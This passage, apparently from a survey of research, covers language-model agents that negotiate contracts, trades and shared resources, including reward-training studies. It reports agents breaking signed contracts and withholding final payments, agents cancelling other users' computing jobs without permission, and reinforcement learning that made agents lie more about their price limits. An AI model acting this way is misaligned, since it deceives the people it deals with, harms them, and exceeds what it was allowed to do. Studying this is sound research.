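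The researchers then gave the agents a fixed format for offers and acceptances. Llama 4 Scout rose to 83.5%, while Llama 3.1 8B stayed at 75.8%. A program that checked each message against the rules before delivering it made the results more consistent but had no clear effect on the average. A fixed format can prevent misunderstandings, but an agent must still work out which good to give up. Newer models come close to the maximum in two-resource trades like this one, so these results mainly apply to small, older models.

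### Contracts for an uncertain future

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* tests contracts whose value depends on what happens after signing, whereas in the tasks so far the value is fixed at signing. A customer and a caterer negotiate a delivery schedule for pizza, pasta and soup, then carry out the contract over 11 weeks, with payments and deliveries in alternate weeks. During that time, ingredients may become more expensive, fail to arrive or spoil. The agents write the contract in ordinary English, and another language model translates it into prices, quantities and payments. The researchers then calculate each side's expected gain if both keep to the contract.

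One benchmark compares the results with three frontiers. The first is calculated as if both sides revealed everything they know. It consists of the contracts that are best for one side at each guaranteed minimum for the other. Only contracts that the parties can carry out with at least 95% probability count.

The second frontier adds contingency clauses, which state what happens if something goes wrong. For example, the caterer may add missing dishes to the next delivery or replace a pizza with two portions of pasta. Such clauses can create value because a caterer that can't be sure of its ingredients would otherwise have to promise very little.

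Neither of the first two frontiers is a fair target for agents with private information, for the reasons Myerson and Satterthwaite gave. The third is closer to a fair target. It comes from a simple program that knows only its own side's information, starts with high demands and lowers them as the deadline approaches.

Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol negotiated in all nine pairings across six environments. Without uncertainty, the contracts were fairly efficient and some were on the Pareto frontier. In the four easier environments, all nine pairings produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. With high uncertainty, seven pairings did so when dish values were higher, and only three did when dish values were low.

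The hardest environment leaves little room for error. A pizza is worth $12 to the customer, and its ingredients cost $4 without uncertainty. With high uncertainty, they cost $6 on average, and only about three quarters of what the caterer orders arrives, so the real cost is around $8. Soup is worth $3 and costs about $3.33 at average prices, but the customer needs some in every delivery. A contract that looks plausible but includes a lot of soup can easily leave one side worse off.

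Some of the loss came from poor choices during the talks. Depending on the model, customer agents passed over a better feasible offer before accepting the final one in up to 28% of cases, and caterer agents did so in up to 31.5%. Caterers also proposed contracts they couldn't reliably fulfil. Between 69% and 89% of their proposals were feasible, compared with at least 96.5% of the customers'.

None of the models added contingency clauses on their own, and the researchers partly blame this for the inefficiency. When prompted to include such clauses, the agents did, but their contracts became hardly any more reliable, so the agents seem to have trouble writing a useful clause even when they know one is needed.

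The researchers also conclude that the language models did worse than the simple concession program, but the comparison favors the program. Its frontier contains the best contracts from many runs with different targets, whereas each pairing's result is an average of three negotiations. More importantly, the frontier proves that good contracts were available to agents that kept their information private.

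Agents may also break the contracts they sign. In a separate test with ready-made contracts, GPT-5.6-Sol as customer broke the contract in 90% of games against a caterer that complied as long as the customer did, typically by withholding the last payment once all the food had arrived. Claude Opus 5 as caterer broke the contract in 42% of games. Withholding a final payment only moves money from one side to the other, but a caterer that stops cooking destroys value. The frontiers are calculated as if both sides comply, so they overstate what owners would receive from agents like these. Telling the models not to break the contract first, or that they would meet the other side again, greatly reduced breaches.

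### Comparison with the theoretical equilibrium

The benchmark in Liang and Xu's supply-chain experiments is a Bayesian equilibrium, which allows for private information. In this equilibrium, each side plays its best strategy given its beliefs and updates those beliefs after every offer.

A buyer and a supplier negotiate an order quantity and a total payment, which only divides the profit between them. The product costs $30 to make and sells for $60, and unsold units are worthless. The buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, while the supplier considers the two equally likely. An extra unit is worth ordering if it has at least a 50% chance of being sold, so the efficient order equals average demand.

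In equilibrium, when the buyer makes the first offer, the offer reveals the buyer's demand and the supplier accepts. When the supplier goes first, it proposes a contract that only a high-demand buyer will accept, and a low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer in the second round. Bargaining lasts 1.25 rounds on average.

The results below come from the 2,160 negotiations in which each of nine models faced a copy of itself. The strongest group was GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max. The middle group was GPT-5-mini, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3-32B, and the weakest group was GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen2.5-14B.

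| Negotiators | Deal rate | Rounds | Share of first best | Share after discounting for delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest models | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% |
| Middle group | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% |
| Weakest models | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% |
| Bayesian equilibrium | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% |

Private information explains little of the inefficiency here, because the equilibrium loses almost no surplus. The strongest models nearly matched the equilibrium terms but took more than twice as long to agree, using the extra rounds to search for the efficient quantity. Suppliers that made the first offer proposed 60.5 units on average, roughly halfway between the efficient quantities for high and low demand. If demand is normally distributed, an order of 60 units captures 83% of the first-best surplus when demand is high and 62% when it is low. The models corrected most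 of this error in later rounds.

Over all nine models, poor terms caused 63% of the shortfall before discounting. Failed negotiations caused 24%, and loss-making deals the remaining 12%.

The discount factors in this stress test ranged from 0.4 to 0.9 per round. Qwen3-Max, the slowest model, captured 98.7% of the surplus before discounting and 50.8% after.

The models also did well when bargaining with models from other companies. All 1,440 negotiations between different companies' strongest models ended in agreement, and every pair of companies averaged at least 95% of the first best. The weakest results came when Qwen3-Max was the supplier. With GPT-5.2 as the buyer, the two models captured 91.9% of the first best, compared with more than 98% when the roles were reversed.

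### What the prompts decide in advance

Models capture over 95% of the surplus in the supply-chain experiments and about 60% in AgenticPay, but the tasks are very different. In the supply-chain experiments, only one number affects the total surplus, and both agents know the costs, the retail price and the possible levels of demand. In AgenticPay, several terms affect the total, and each agent knows only half of what it needs to find the best settings. The models also differ, so the comparison can't establish the cause, but it fits the idea that discovering the other side's priorities is the main difficulty.

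The prompts in AgenticPay make it harder for agents to discover each other's priorities. They require each agent to keep the weights it places on the terms confidential. An agent that obeys strictly can't explain that fast delivery matters more to it than returns, although this would often help both sides. Before each message, the agent also writes private notes under fixed headings, which cover the other side's reservation price and tactics but not its priorities among the terms. Each reply, including the notes, is limited to 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. Models allowed to speak more openly and think for longer could do considerably better, so the low scores describe how the models perform under these instructions.

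Other instructions make the task easier than real negotiation. Every agent is given its owner's preferences as exact amounts, but few people could say in dollars what a day's delay is worth to them. Liang and Xu also give the agents the profit formulas and tell them to reject any contract that loses money. The weakest models still accepted many losing contracts, which suggests calculation errors or carelessness more than a misunderstanding of the goal.

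The results also depend on the assumed shape of the preferences. Liu and colleagues rescored their agreements as if each improvement in a term were worth less than the one before. All models stayed far below the maximum, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved slightly ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The agents didn't negotiate again with the new preferences, so this tests the scoring more than the agents. Under such preferences, meeting in the middle can be efficient, and a model that tends to do so might do much better.

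### One agent for everyone as a ceiling

A low score against the mathematical maximum can mean that agents bargain badly or that the task is difficult even for one agent with all the information. To separate these explanations, *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares how a coordinator, a single agent that serves every user, performs on the same task as a team in which each user has their own agent and the agents can exchange messages.

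In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight computing budget that is too small for all their jobs. The score is the value of the completed jobs as a share of the value of the best possible plan. Claude Opus 5 scored 64% when a single coordinator saw everything and 30% when the work was divided among a team of separate agents. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 32% and 12%. Claude Opus 5 therefore fell 36 percentage points short of the best plan even with a coordinator, and lost another 34 when the work was divided. Without the coordinator's score for comparison, the team's whole 70-point shortfall might look like a failure to cooperate.

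The gap was smaller when four users wanted to merge their changes into shared software before a deadline. The Claude Opus 5 team reached 81% and the coordinator 92%. In a third setting, a fully booked clinic had to find appointments for urgent patients. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, the GPT-5.6-sol team succeeded in 92.8% of cases and the coordinator in 96.8%. When the facts were spread over several calls, the team's success rate fell to 56.9% and the coordinator's to 92.6%.

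When Claude Opus 5 teams failed to help a patient whose facts were scattered, some agent had all the facts by the end in 80% of cases, so sharing information wasn't the only difficulty. In the computing task, many agents did nothing. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from 4 to 16 agents.

The coordinator is a useful reference, but teams can beat it. Paliskara and colleagues added a leader with no jobs of its own to the computing teams and told it to rank jobs by value. These teams did better than the coordinator with 4 and 8 users, but not with 16. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the Claude Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%, though the same instructions might have helped the coordinator too. Much of the original gap therefore came from poor organisation rather than unresolvable conflicts of interest.

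These tasks also differ from negotiations because the agents compete for a shared resource without formal offers to accept or reject. In the computing and software settings, the score is total value, which can rise without a Pareto improvement. For example, a coordinator can raise it by cancelling one user's jobs to make room for another's, which leaves the first user worse off. Teams of GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, and runs with such interference usually scored higher. Money spent on jobs that never finish is a clearer loss, because another user could have had it without leaving anyone worse off. Larger teams tended to lose value in this way.

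## Language models trained by reinforcement learning to bargain

Developers can train a language model further to bargain, using a reward calculated from its deals. Several groups did this in 2026, and their agents usually earned more for their owners. It is much less clear whether the outcomes became more efficient for the two sides together, because most of the training involved haggling over price, where any deal that suits both sides is already efficient.

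### Binding offers and free talk

Bergemann and colleagues keep binding offers separate from messages so that software can calculate rewards automatically from the exact terms agreed. Each agent writes private reasoning and then issues up to three commands per turn, such as making an offer, answering one or sending a message. A seller can write that $70 might be possible, but the buyer can't accept that price until the seller formally offers it. Talks last at most ten rounds.

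Before training anything, the researchers used this environment to compare five models from 2025, all now outdated, in 15,000 negotiations. When a worthwhile deal existed, average deal rates ranged from 86% to 98%. OpenAI's o3 had the highest deal rate in both roles, 98.0% as buyer and 95.6% as seller. It also took the largest share of the gains, 47.2% as buyer and 77.0% as seller. As seller, it opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded faster than any of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as buyer and had the lowest share, 24.3%, and the lowest deal rate. So an agent can bargain hard without losing deals, but five models are too few to show which bargaining behavior caused the result.

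Some agents also made deals they should have refused. GPT-4.1 sold to o3 below its own cost in 11.5% of negotiations where no price suited both sides.

These rates weight every deal equally, whatever its surplus. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash closed 80% of deals in the second-lowest fifth of buyer values and 90% in the highest fifth, where the gains from trade tend to be larger. It therefore probably lost a smaller share of the gains than of the deals.

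### Imitation, then trial and error

The researchers then trained two small Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), starting with imitation. A larger model, DeepSeek-R1, bargained against itself, and the Qwen models learned to predict each turn from the turns before it. The researchers deleted DeepSeek-R1's reasoning from those earlier turns, so the Qwen models saw only what a negotiator would see.

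Next came reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1, which stayed fixed. The method was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The learner negotiates the same case eight times, with the same item and the same limits, and the method compares the eight rewards:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / (group's standard deviation + 0.0001)

The update makes the words in attempts with a positive advantage more likely, but it limits the size of each step and penalises the model for drifting far from the imitation model. Comparing attempts at the same case matters because a $20 profit may be excellent for one item and poor for another.

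The reward has four parts. The learner gets up to 0.5 points each for writing commands in a valid format, writing commands that run, and being consistent, such as by not accepting a worse deal than one it refused earlier. The fourth part is worth up to 1 point for the learner's share of the gains, and is zero if there is no deal.

Suppose the learner is the bicycle buyer with a limit of $100, facing a seller with a limit of $60. It earns the full 1.5 points for format and consistency every time, and each outcome below occurs in two of the eight attempts.

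| Outcome | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Buys at $80 | 2.00 | +1.51 |
| Buys at $90 | 1.75 | +0.30 |
| Walks away | 1.50 | −0.90 |
| Buys at $110 | 1.50 | −0.90 |

The average reward is 1.6875, with a standard deviation of 0.207. Overpaying by $10 gets the same reward as walking away. If no acceptable price exists, a buyer with full marks for format gets 1.5 points whether it refuses or overpays, so all eight advantages are zero and the model learns nothing about when to refuse.

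### Better terms, fewer deals

The table shows the results against GPT-4.1 when a worthwhile deal existed. Each cell gives the figure for the original model, then after imitation, then after reinforcement learning. The last column is the product of the other two and approximates an owner's average result, counting failed talks as zero.

| Learner | Deal rate | Own share of gains, per deal | Own share, all talks |
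|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer | 70% → 86% → 70% | 22% → 41% → 20% | 16% → 35% → 14% |
| 8B seller | 80% → 70% → 78% | 33% → 61% → 32% | 26% → 43% → 25% |
| 14B buyer | 97% → 72% → 96% | 23% → 45% → 22% | 23% → 32% → 21% |
| 14B seller | 97% → 49% → 99% | 39% → 58% → 40% | 38% → 29% → 40% |

Imitation roughly doubled the learner's share of the gains in most cases, but it also lowered the deal rate in three of the four. The 14B buyer shows most clearly the conflict between the owner's interest and the joint interest of the two sides. Its owner's average share rose from 23% to 32%, but the two sides closed only 72% of worthwhile trades, down from 97%. Reinforcement learning then reversed nearly all of these changes, both good and bad.

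Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which can give credit for surplus only when a deal closes and so pushes the model to close. The reward also does not distinguish a sensible refusal from a losing deal. The 8B seller's behaviour when no deal was worthwhile fits this explanation. Imitation learning cut its loss-making sales to GPT-4.1 from 4% to 0.5%, and reinforcement learning brought them back to 4%. Against o3-mini, which was not used in its training, the rate was 6.5%.

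But the diagnosis doesn't explain all the results in the table. In three of the four rows, the learner's average share over all talks fell during reinforcement learning, although the reward included that share. A learner that simply maximized the reward for surplus would have kept what it learned from imitation. The 8B buyer even closed fewer deals after reinforcement learning, which a push to close deals cannot explain.

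The rewards for format and consistency may have mattered more than intended, since together they are worth up to 1.5 points, while surplus is worth only 1. Oddly, the researchers report that in the first 20 steps the models were learning to write valid commands and rarely completed a negotiation, although imitation had supposedly taught them to do both. Perhaps the early steps of reinforcement learning erased much of what the models had learned from imitation, but the published results aren't enough to tell.

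### Making bad deals costly

In a study from the same month, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used a reward that does distinguish refusing from overpaying. Verifiable here means that a program calculates the reward from the price and the two limits, with no human or model judging the conversation. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as a buyer, without any imitation stage:

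reward = (buyer's limit − price) / |buyer's limit − seller's limit|

The buyer earned zero if there was no deal. If the buyer's limit was $50 and the seller's cost was $60, any purchase earned the buyer a negative reward, so refusing was the best choice. The buyer also got −1 for offering more than its limit. The seller was an untrained copy of the same model, and the software blocked any sale below the seller's cost, so the buyer could not profit by tricking the seller into a loss.

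Training went through four phases. Over the first 12 updates, the buyer learned to open with much lower bids. The bids then became so low that talks broke down, and the deal rate fell to its lowest point. From about the 20th update, the buyer raised its opening bids and the deal rate recovered. After the 30th, it lowered them again, but it kept the seller talking for longer and still closed about 90% of deals. Liu and colleagues attribute the last phase to better persuasion, though they don't separate the effect of the buyer's words from the effect of better-timed offers.

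On 128 products not used in training, the trained buyer reached a deal 92% of the time, up from 73% for the original model and the same as GPT-5.4. It took 84% of the gains per deal, compared with 44% for GPT-5.4. In this case, training for one side's profit helped the owner and also led to deals that the original model would have lost.

The result changed when the seller was GPT-5.4, a tougher partner that the buyer had not trained against. The trained buyer closed only 75.0% of deals, while GPT-5.4 as the buyer closed 91.4%. The trained buyer's owner still got a larger average share, either 31% or 41%, compared with 17% or 18% for GPT-5.4's owner. The trained buyer's figure is uncertain because the study reports 0.408 as both its average reward over all talks and its share per deal, which can't both be right if a quarter of talks failed. In either case, an owner would choose the trained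 buyer, even though the buyer and seller would then lose about 25% of worthwhile trades instead of 9%.

### What training does to the other side

Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model to play a version of Chatterjee and Samuelson's sealed-price game with several rounds and messages. They rewarded the model for its own share of the gains from trade. A buyer trained against a fixed seller lowered the average price by about 45% of the available gains. A seller trained against a fixed buyer raised it by 35% or 47% of the gains, depending on the learning rule.

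With the stronger of those sellers, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money on average. The seller's reward was not capped at the buyer's limit. In the bicycle example, a sale at $110 would count as 125% of the gains for the seller, more than in any deal the buyer should accept. The software in the study by Liu and colleagues prevented this way of getting a higher reward.

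Training also made the agents less honest. GPT-5.2 rated the truthfulness of each agent's claims about its limit from 0, for outright lies, to 4, for being fully helpful even against its own interest. Untrained models scored only 1.0 to 1.3 when they knew both limits and the other side did not. Training lowered the small Qwen3 model's score by 0.35 points as a buyer and by up to 0.72 as a seller, though the reward had no term for deception. The drop is more convincing than the absolute scores, which depend on a single model's judgement, because the same model rated the agents before and after training.

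An agent that learns to mislead about prices might also misstate its priorities in deals with several terms, where lies can do more damage, but this study does not test that.

The researchers also trained one model to play both buyer and seller against itself. The total gains realised fell by up to 14% of what was available. Every pair could have reached a worthwhile deal, so the whole drop came from failed talks. In one condition, the average agreed price rose by 21% of the gains, but the seller's average income rose by only 15% because fewer deals closed. The buyer's average income fell by 22%.

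Self-play can be used without changing the model. In 2023, Fu and co-authors had a model bargain with itself, used a second model as a critic to pick strong transcripts, and added those transcripts to later prompts. Bergemann and colleagues credit this method with better prices, but better prices do not make a deal more efficient.

### What to reward

These studies reward an agent mainly for its own surplus. A developer could instead reward joint surplus, or simply reaching a deal. We can compare these three rewards using the earlier bicycle sale, in which a compromise on delivery, with no right of return, wasted $11 of a possible $43 in joint surplus.

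| Outcome | Buyer's own surplus | Joint surplus | Deal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | $0 | $0 | No |
| Compromise terms at $80 | $8 | $32 | Yes |
| Compromise terms at $70 | $18 | $32 | Yes |
| Best terms at $87 | $18 | $43 | Yes |

A buyer rewarded for its own surplus can raise that surplus from $8 to $18 by haggling $10 off the price or by finding better terms. The reward encourages it to look for better terms, because they leave more surplus to share, but a rise in reward isn't enough to tell which of the two it learned.

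Joint surplus does distinguish between the last two rows, but a buyer trained on it earns the same reward at any price. A selfish seller could therefore take nearly everything, as happened to the prosocial agents in Cao and colleagues' fruit-dividing game. Rewarding deals alone is the weakest option because all three deals in the table would earn the same reward, as would paying $110 for the bare bicycle.

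Some researchers want measures of bargaining to reflect what people like in a negotiator. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025) argues that fairness, satisfaction and trustworthiness matter as well as profit, and notes that few measures include human preferences. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) introduces AgoraBench, a benchmark of varied markets, and MERIT, a score that combines profit with a measure called the acquisition ratio to match human preferences more closely. Prompting or fine-tuning with MERIT raised deal rates in several models.

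Bargaining the way people prefer may make agents more pleasant to deal with, but it is only indirect evidence about efficiency. Bergemann and colleagues cite research in which human negotiators routinely left value unclaimed even when their interests were compatible, so an agent that bargains the way people prefer could do the same.

The owner of a negotiation agent will usually want it to pursue the owner's own surplus. The practical solution is to train the agent on that surplus and measure joint surplus separately.

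### Why haggling can't show better trading

Training agents to bargain only over price can't teach them to find better terms. In one negotiation from the April study by Liu and colleagues, a buyer with a limit of $56 wanted a bottle of cologne that cost the seller $23.24. The untrained model opened at $50 and eventually offered its full $56, while the trained model opened at $10 and paid $30. The lower price is much better for the buyer, but a sale at either price creates the same combined gain of $32.76. Price-only training can still change how many worthwhile deals close, how many bad ones the agents avoid, and who gets the money.

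A negotiation can test whether agents trade better only if it includes terms that the two sides value differently. The small networks of Lewis and colleagues negotiated over such terms, and reward training mostly moved points from the partner to the learner. Today's language models are far more capable and might learn something different. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* is better suited to testing this than the price-only studies because it measures trained language models against an efficient deal.

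Another test is whether an agent chooses the right trading partner. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a seller with one item who talks privately to three buyers. The seller can send seven messages in total and at most three to any buyer, so it can't question everyone at length. In one case, a stroller accessory cost the seller $18.75, and the most the buyers would pay was $17.64, $25.83 and $38.37. A sale to the third buyer creates a surplus of $19.62, compared with $7.08 for the second.

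The seller's reward was its own profit as a share of the profit at list price, or −1 if it broke the rules or sold at a loss. The seller never learned the buyers' limits, and their opening bids revealed almost nothing about those limits. After training, it typically asked several buyers for the list price and waited to see who raised their bid. It sold the accessory to the right buyer for $32.50.

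Over the whole test, 99.5% of the trained seller's deals went to the buyer with the highest limit, compared with 57% for the original model. The deal rate also rose from 36% to 83%. The trained seller therefore sold to the highest-limit buyer in 82% of negotiations, while no other model did so in more than about 31%. Here, rewarding the seller only for its own gain clearly increased joint surplus, because the buyer who values the item most can also pay the most.

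The task was easier than it sounds because there was always exactly one buyer, out of three, with a limit at or above the list price. The seller could find that buyer just by holding out for the list price. The researchers then changed the market to five buyers with limits drawn from a single wide range, more varied bargaining styles and free opening bids. The trained seller still earned the most, but its deal rate fell to 71%, while untrained models closed up to 96%. Of the deals the trained seller made, 71% were with the best buyer.

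The trained seller sold to the best buyer in about 50% of negotiations. GPT-5.1 without extended reasoning did so in about 63%, even though it spoke to barely more than one buyer on average. When buyers could choose their opening bids, the highest bid came from the best buyer 64% of the time, so pursuing the highest bidder worked well. The trained seller's extra profit came from better prices, and the sales it refused probably reduced the value created in the market as a whole.

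### Matching products to buyers

Of these studies, *Learning to Sell* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a test of better trading. A seller has three similar products and three buyers, who each want only one and value the products differently. Each deal settles both the price and which product the buyer gets. The seller again gets seven messages and a reward based only on its own profit.

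In one test case, the products were video recorders. The table shows the surplus each possible sale would create, calculated from the buyers' hidden values and the seller's costs.

| | Recorder 1 | Recorder 2 | Recorder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer 1 | $92 | $94 | $4 |
| Buyer 2 | $137 | $152 | No gain |
| Buyer 3 | $67 | $50 | $2 |

The best plan sells recorder 1 to buyer 1, recorder 2 to buyer 2 and recorder 3 to buyer 3, for a total of $246. Buyer 2 values recorder 1 more than buyer 1 does, but selling it to buyer 2 would leave a total of at most $233. The trained seller sold recorder 1 to buyer 1 for $140, as in the best plan. This may have been luck, since the seller had not yet made buyer 2 an offer and mentioned the certainty of a sale in its private reasoning.

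One of Liu and colleagues' two measures of matching is how often a sold product went to the buyer who valued it most. This rose from 54% before training to 69% after. The best of the larger untrained models reached 62%. But this measure can count the right sale as a mistake, as the recorders show, and the researchers acknowledge that a perfect matching can score below 100%.

The other measure is how often the seller at some point offered a buyer the product that the most profitable plan assigned to them. This rose from 55% to 84%, compared with 65% for the best untrained competitor. But one message can quote prices for all the products, so a seller could score 100% by sending such a list to each of the three buyers. It would still have four messages left and would not have learned anything about what the buyers wanted.

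The trained seller also sold only 65% of its products, while the larger models sold 71% to 78%. If unsold products count as misses, about 44% of all its products reached the buyer who valued them most, compared with about 44% for GPT-5.4 and 46% for Kimi K2.6 without extended reasoning. There is therefore little sign that it matched products to buyers better than the larger models did. Training clearly improved on the original model, which got 36% of products to the buyers who valued them most and broke the rules in 43% of negotiations. The trained model also earned a higher profit than any of the larger ones, 42.5% of the full list-price margin against 39.2% for the best of them.

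The results do not include the total value of the completed sales as a share of the best possible total. The researchers could calculate this share from the hidden values they already use for scoring. A good second-best match would add to it, an unsold recorder would reduce it, and the seller's profit from higher prices alone would not affect it.

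## Experiments on why value is left unclaimed

Agents may miss efficient deals because they don't know what the other side wants, because they know and use the knowledge to demand more, or because they know and fail to use it. The remedy depends on the cause, since sharing more information helps in the first case but may make the second worse. Benchmarks such as AgenticPay, where agents wasted a third or more of the surplus, can't distinguish these causes if they never vary what the agents know.

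*Who Should Know What?* (November 2026) varies only how much each agent knows about the other side's values. Ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, played three games against copies of themselves at three levels of disclosure. At the lowest level, each agent knew only its own values. At the middle level, it also received coarse information, such as which good the other side preferred. At the highest level, it received the other side's exact values.

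### Finding a good trade and keeping it

In the first game, two agents barter two goods without money. They can exchange up to eight messages and make up to three offers each. Each agent holds several units of one good and a single unit of the other, and prefers the good its partner has more of.

In one of the 90 markets, with the goods renamed, A holds three apples and one pear, and B holds one apple and three pears. A values an apple at 40 and a pear at 60. B values an apple at 90 and a pear at 10.

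| Trade | A's gain | B's gain | Total | Joint surplus share | Pareto-efficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One apple for one pear | 20 | 80 | 100 | 33% | No |
| Three apples for three pears | 60 | 240 | 300 | 100% | Yes |
| One apple for three pears | 140 | 60 | 200 | 67% | Yes |

The researchers give each negotiation two scores. Candidate quality, *Q*, is the score of the best offer that either agent made, counting only offers that leave neither side worse off than no trade. Realised performance, *W*, is the score of the final outcome, with zero for no deal. In this game both are joint surplus shares. The realisation gap is the difference between them:

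*L* = *Q* − *W*

Suppose B proposes swapping all three apples for all three pears, A replies by offering one apple for the three pears, and B accepts. Then *Q* is 100% because the agents found the best trade, *W* is 67% because they settled on a worse one, and *L* is 33 percentage points. If they had never found the best trade and had only discussed swapping one for one, *Q* and *W* would both be 33% and *L* would be zero.

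A replies with an extractive counteroffer, which raises the proposer's own gain but lowers the partner's gain and the total. Here A's gain rises from 60 to 140, and B's falls from 240 to 60.

*Q* can overstate discovery, because an agent can propose the best trade without recognising that it is the best. In these markets, swapping everything always gives the largest total, and an agent that knows only its partner's ranking can tell that both sides would gain from that swap.

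### Exact values helped some models and hurt others

The table shows the share of the maximum gains that pairs of four of the models realised.

| Model | With rankings | With exact values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |

Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 also did worse with exact values, but Grok 4.3 did better. The two models in the table that improved had started near 70%, so they still had good trades to find. The other two were already close to the maximum, and the extra detail mainly helped them decide how much to demand.

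The clearest example is GPT-6 Sol in the 30 markets where B had more scope for extraction. With exact values, extractive counteroffers rose from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation. B's gain rose by 11.1% of the maximum total, but A's fell by 22.5%. GPT-6 Luna also made more of these counteroffers in every group of markets, but its total gains rose, so the number of such counteroffers alone does not predict a loss.

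A deal in this game can have a lower total and still be Pareto-efficient. Swapping one apple for three pears scores only 67%, but B has no pears left to offer, so any change that helps B must hurt A. The same is true in every market of this kind once one side has handed over all of its abundant good. GPT-6 Sol's share could therefore have dropped from 97.7% to 90.8% even if all its deals had been Pareto-efficient. The study doesn't report Pareto rates.

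The improvement in Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3 is easier to interpret because exact values raised the average gains of both A and B in all three groups of markets.

The prompt also encouraged extraction by making an agent's own gain its sole objective and instructing any agent with exact values to calculate what its partner would gain from each serious candidate deal. An owner might well give such instructions, but agents with less selfish ones might use the same information differently. The researchers ran the models at low reasoning effort and did not repeat runs, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

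### More goods, more messages and a mediator

With ten goods instead of two, swapping everything captures only 43% to 72% of the maximum, because some transfers now reduce the total. Giving the models exact values instead of rankings improved the best offer for all ten models and the final outcome for nine, with GPT-6 Sol almost unchanged. GPT-5.1 rose from 63.8% of the maximum to 80.4%. The test used only six distinct markets, each played twice with the names of the goods swapped, but the direction of the effect was consistent.

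Conversation can partly replace disclosure. When the message limit rose from two to twelve, GPT-5.1 gained 30.6 percentage points if the agents started out knowing only their own values, but 2.8 points if they knew each other's exact values. Eight of the ten models showed the same pattern. Both results suggest that agents lose value by not knowing the other side's preferences when the best trade is hard to find.

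The researchers also tried a mediator, a third copy of the model instructed to maximise the total value. It proposed one trade, which each agent privately accepted or rejected. When the mediator had the agents' exact values, it came close to the maximum for all four models tested. When it had less information, direct negotiation did better because the agents could learn from each other, while the mediator had to guess.

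So exact values may be most useful to someone with no stake in the division. But the mediator differed from the negotiators in its goal and procedure as well as its information, so the comparison can't show which of these mattered. The researchers also gave it the true values. Self-interested parties who had to report their own values might misstate them, as A and B did for the books, hats and ball.

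### Prices and sealed bids

In the second game, a buyer and a seller haggle over one item. The score is the Nash product, scaled so that an even split scores 1 and no deal scores 0. It combines efficiency with fairness, and the two can move in opposite directions. With six messages, exact values raised Grok 4.7's deal rate from 80% to 100%, but the average score of its agreements fell from 0.89 to 0.17. The overall score, which counts failed talks as 0, fell from 0.71 to 0.17. Pareto efficiency still improved, because every worthwhile sale went through and only the division became more lopsided. Grok 4.7 sellers took 98.7% of the gains when they opened the talks and 17.4% when the buyer did.

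Knowing the other side's limit doesn't always bring a better price. In the grocery experiments by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, the side that knew both limits got the smaller share of the gains. The researchers suggest that the better-informed side conceded toward an extreme opening offer from the other side.

The third game is a one-shot market with no dialogue. Three buyers and three sellers each submit one final price at the same time. The auction pairs the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and so on, as long as the bid is at least as high as the asking price. Each pair trades at the midpoint of its two prices. At the middle level of disclosure, agents know how the buyers rank by value and the sellers by cost.

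Telling the agents both sides' exact values reduced the realised gains of nine of the ten models. Claude Opus 5.5's gains fell from 94.6% to 64.1% of the maximum, and Grok 4.7's fell from 97.4% to 62.1%. Suppose a buyer values the item at $80, the seller's cost is $20, and each knows both figures. The buyer may bid $30 and the seller may ask for $70. The bid is then below the asking price, so they lose a $60 gain that both knew was available. In a conversation, either could have changed its offer in the next message.

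The agents had no private information, so it can't explain this loss. They failed to coordinate on one of many acceptable prices, much like the players in the Bach or Stravinsky game. Candidate quality stayed above 99%, but that is weak evidence that the agents had identified the good trades. Because of the auction's sorting rule, *Q* is 100% whenever buyers with higher values bid more and sellers with lower costs ask for less.

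Most of these patterns held when different models negotiated with each other. The researchers tested all six pairings of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.3. In the auction, exact values lowered the total for every pairing, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points. In the two-good barter, the pairing of Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3 gained 10.8 to 23.8 points, while the pairing of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 9.6 points wherever one side had more scope for extraction. Gemini 3.7 Flash had been the only model to benefit from exact values in auctions among its own copies, but the total fell when it was paired with any of the other three, so results between copies again poorly predicted results between different models.

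### Knowing what the partner wants

Cosentino and colleagues studied how agents used their information when negotiating car purchases. The buyer, the seller, both or neither received a ranked list of what the other side wanted. The researchers ran the main experiments with Qwen3-235B and repeated them with DeepSeek-R1, both 2025 models.

The informed side didn't benefit much. When only the seller had the list, its average utility fell by 0.044 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the buyer's rose by 0.069. DeepSeek-R1 showed the same pattern.

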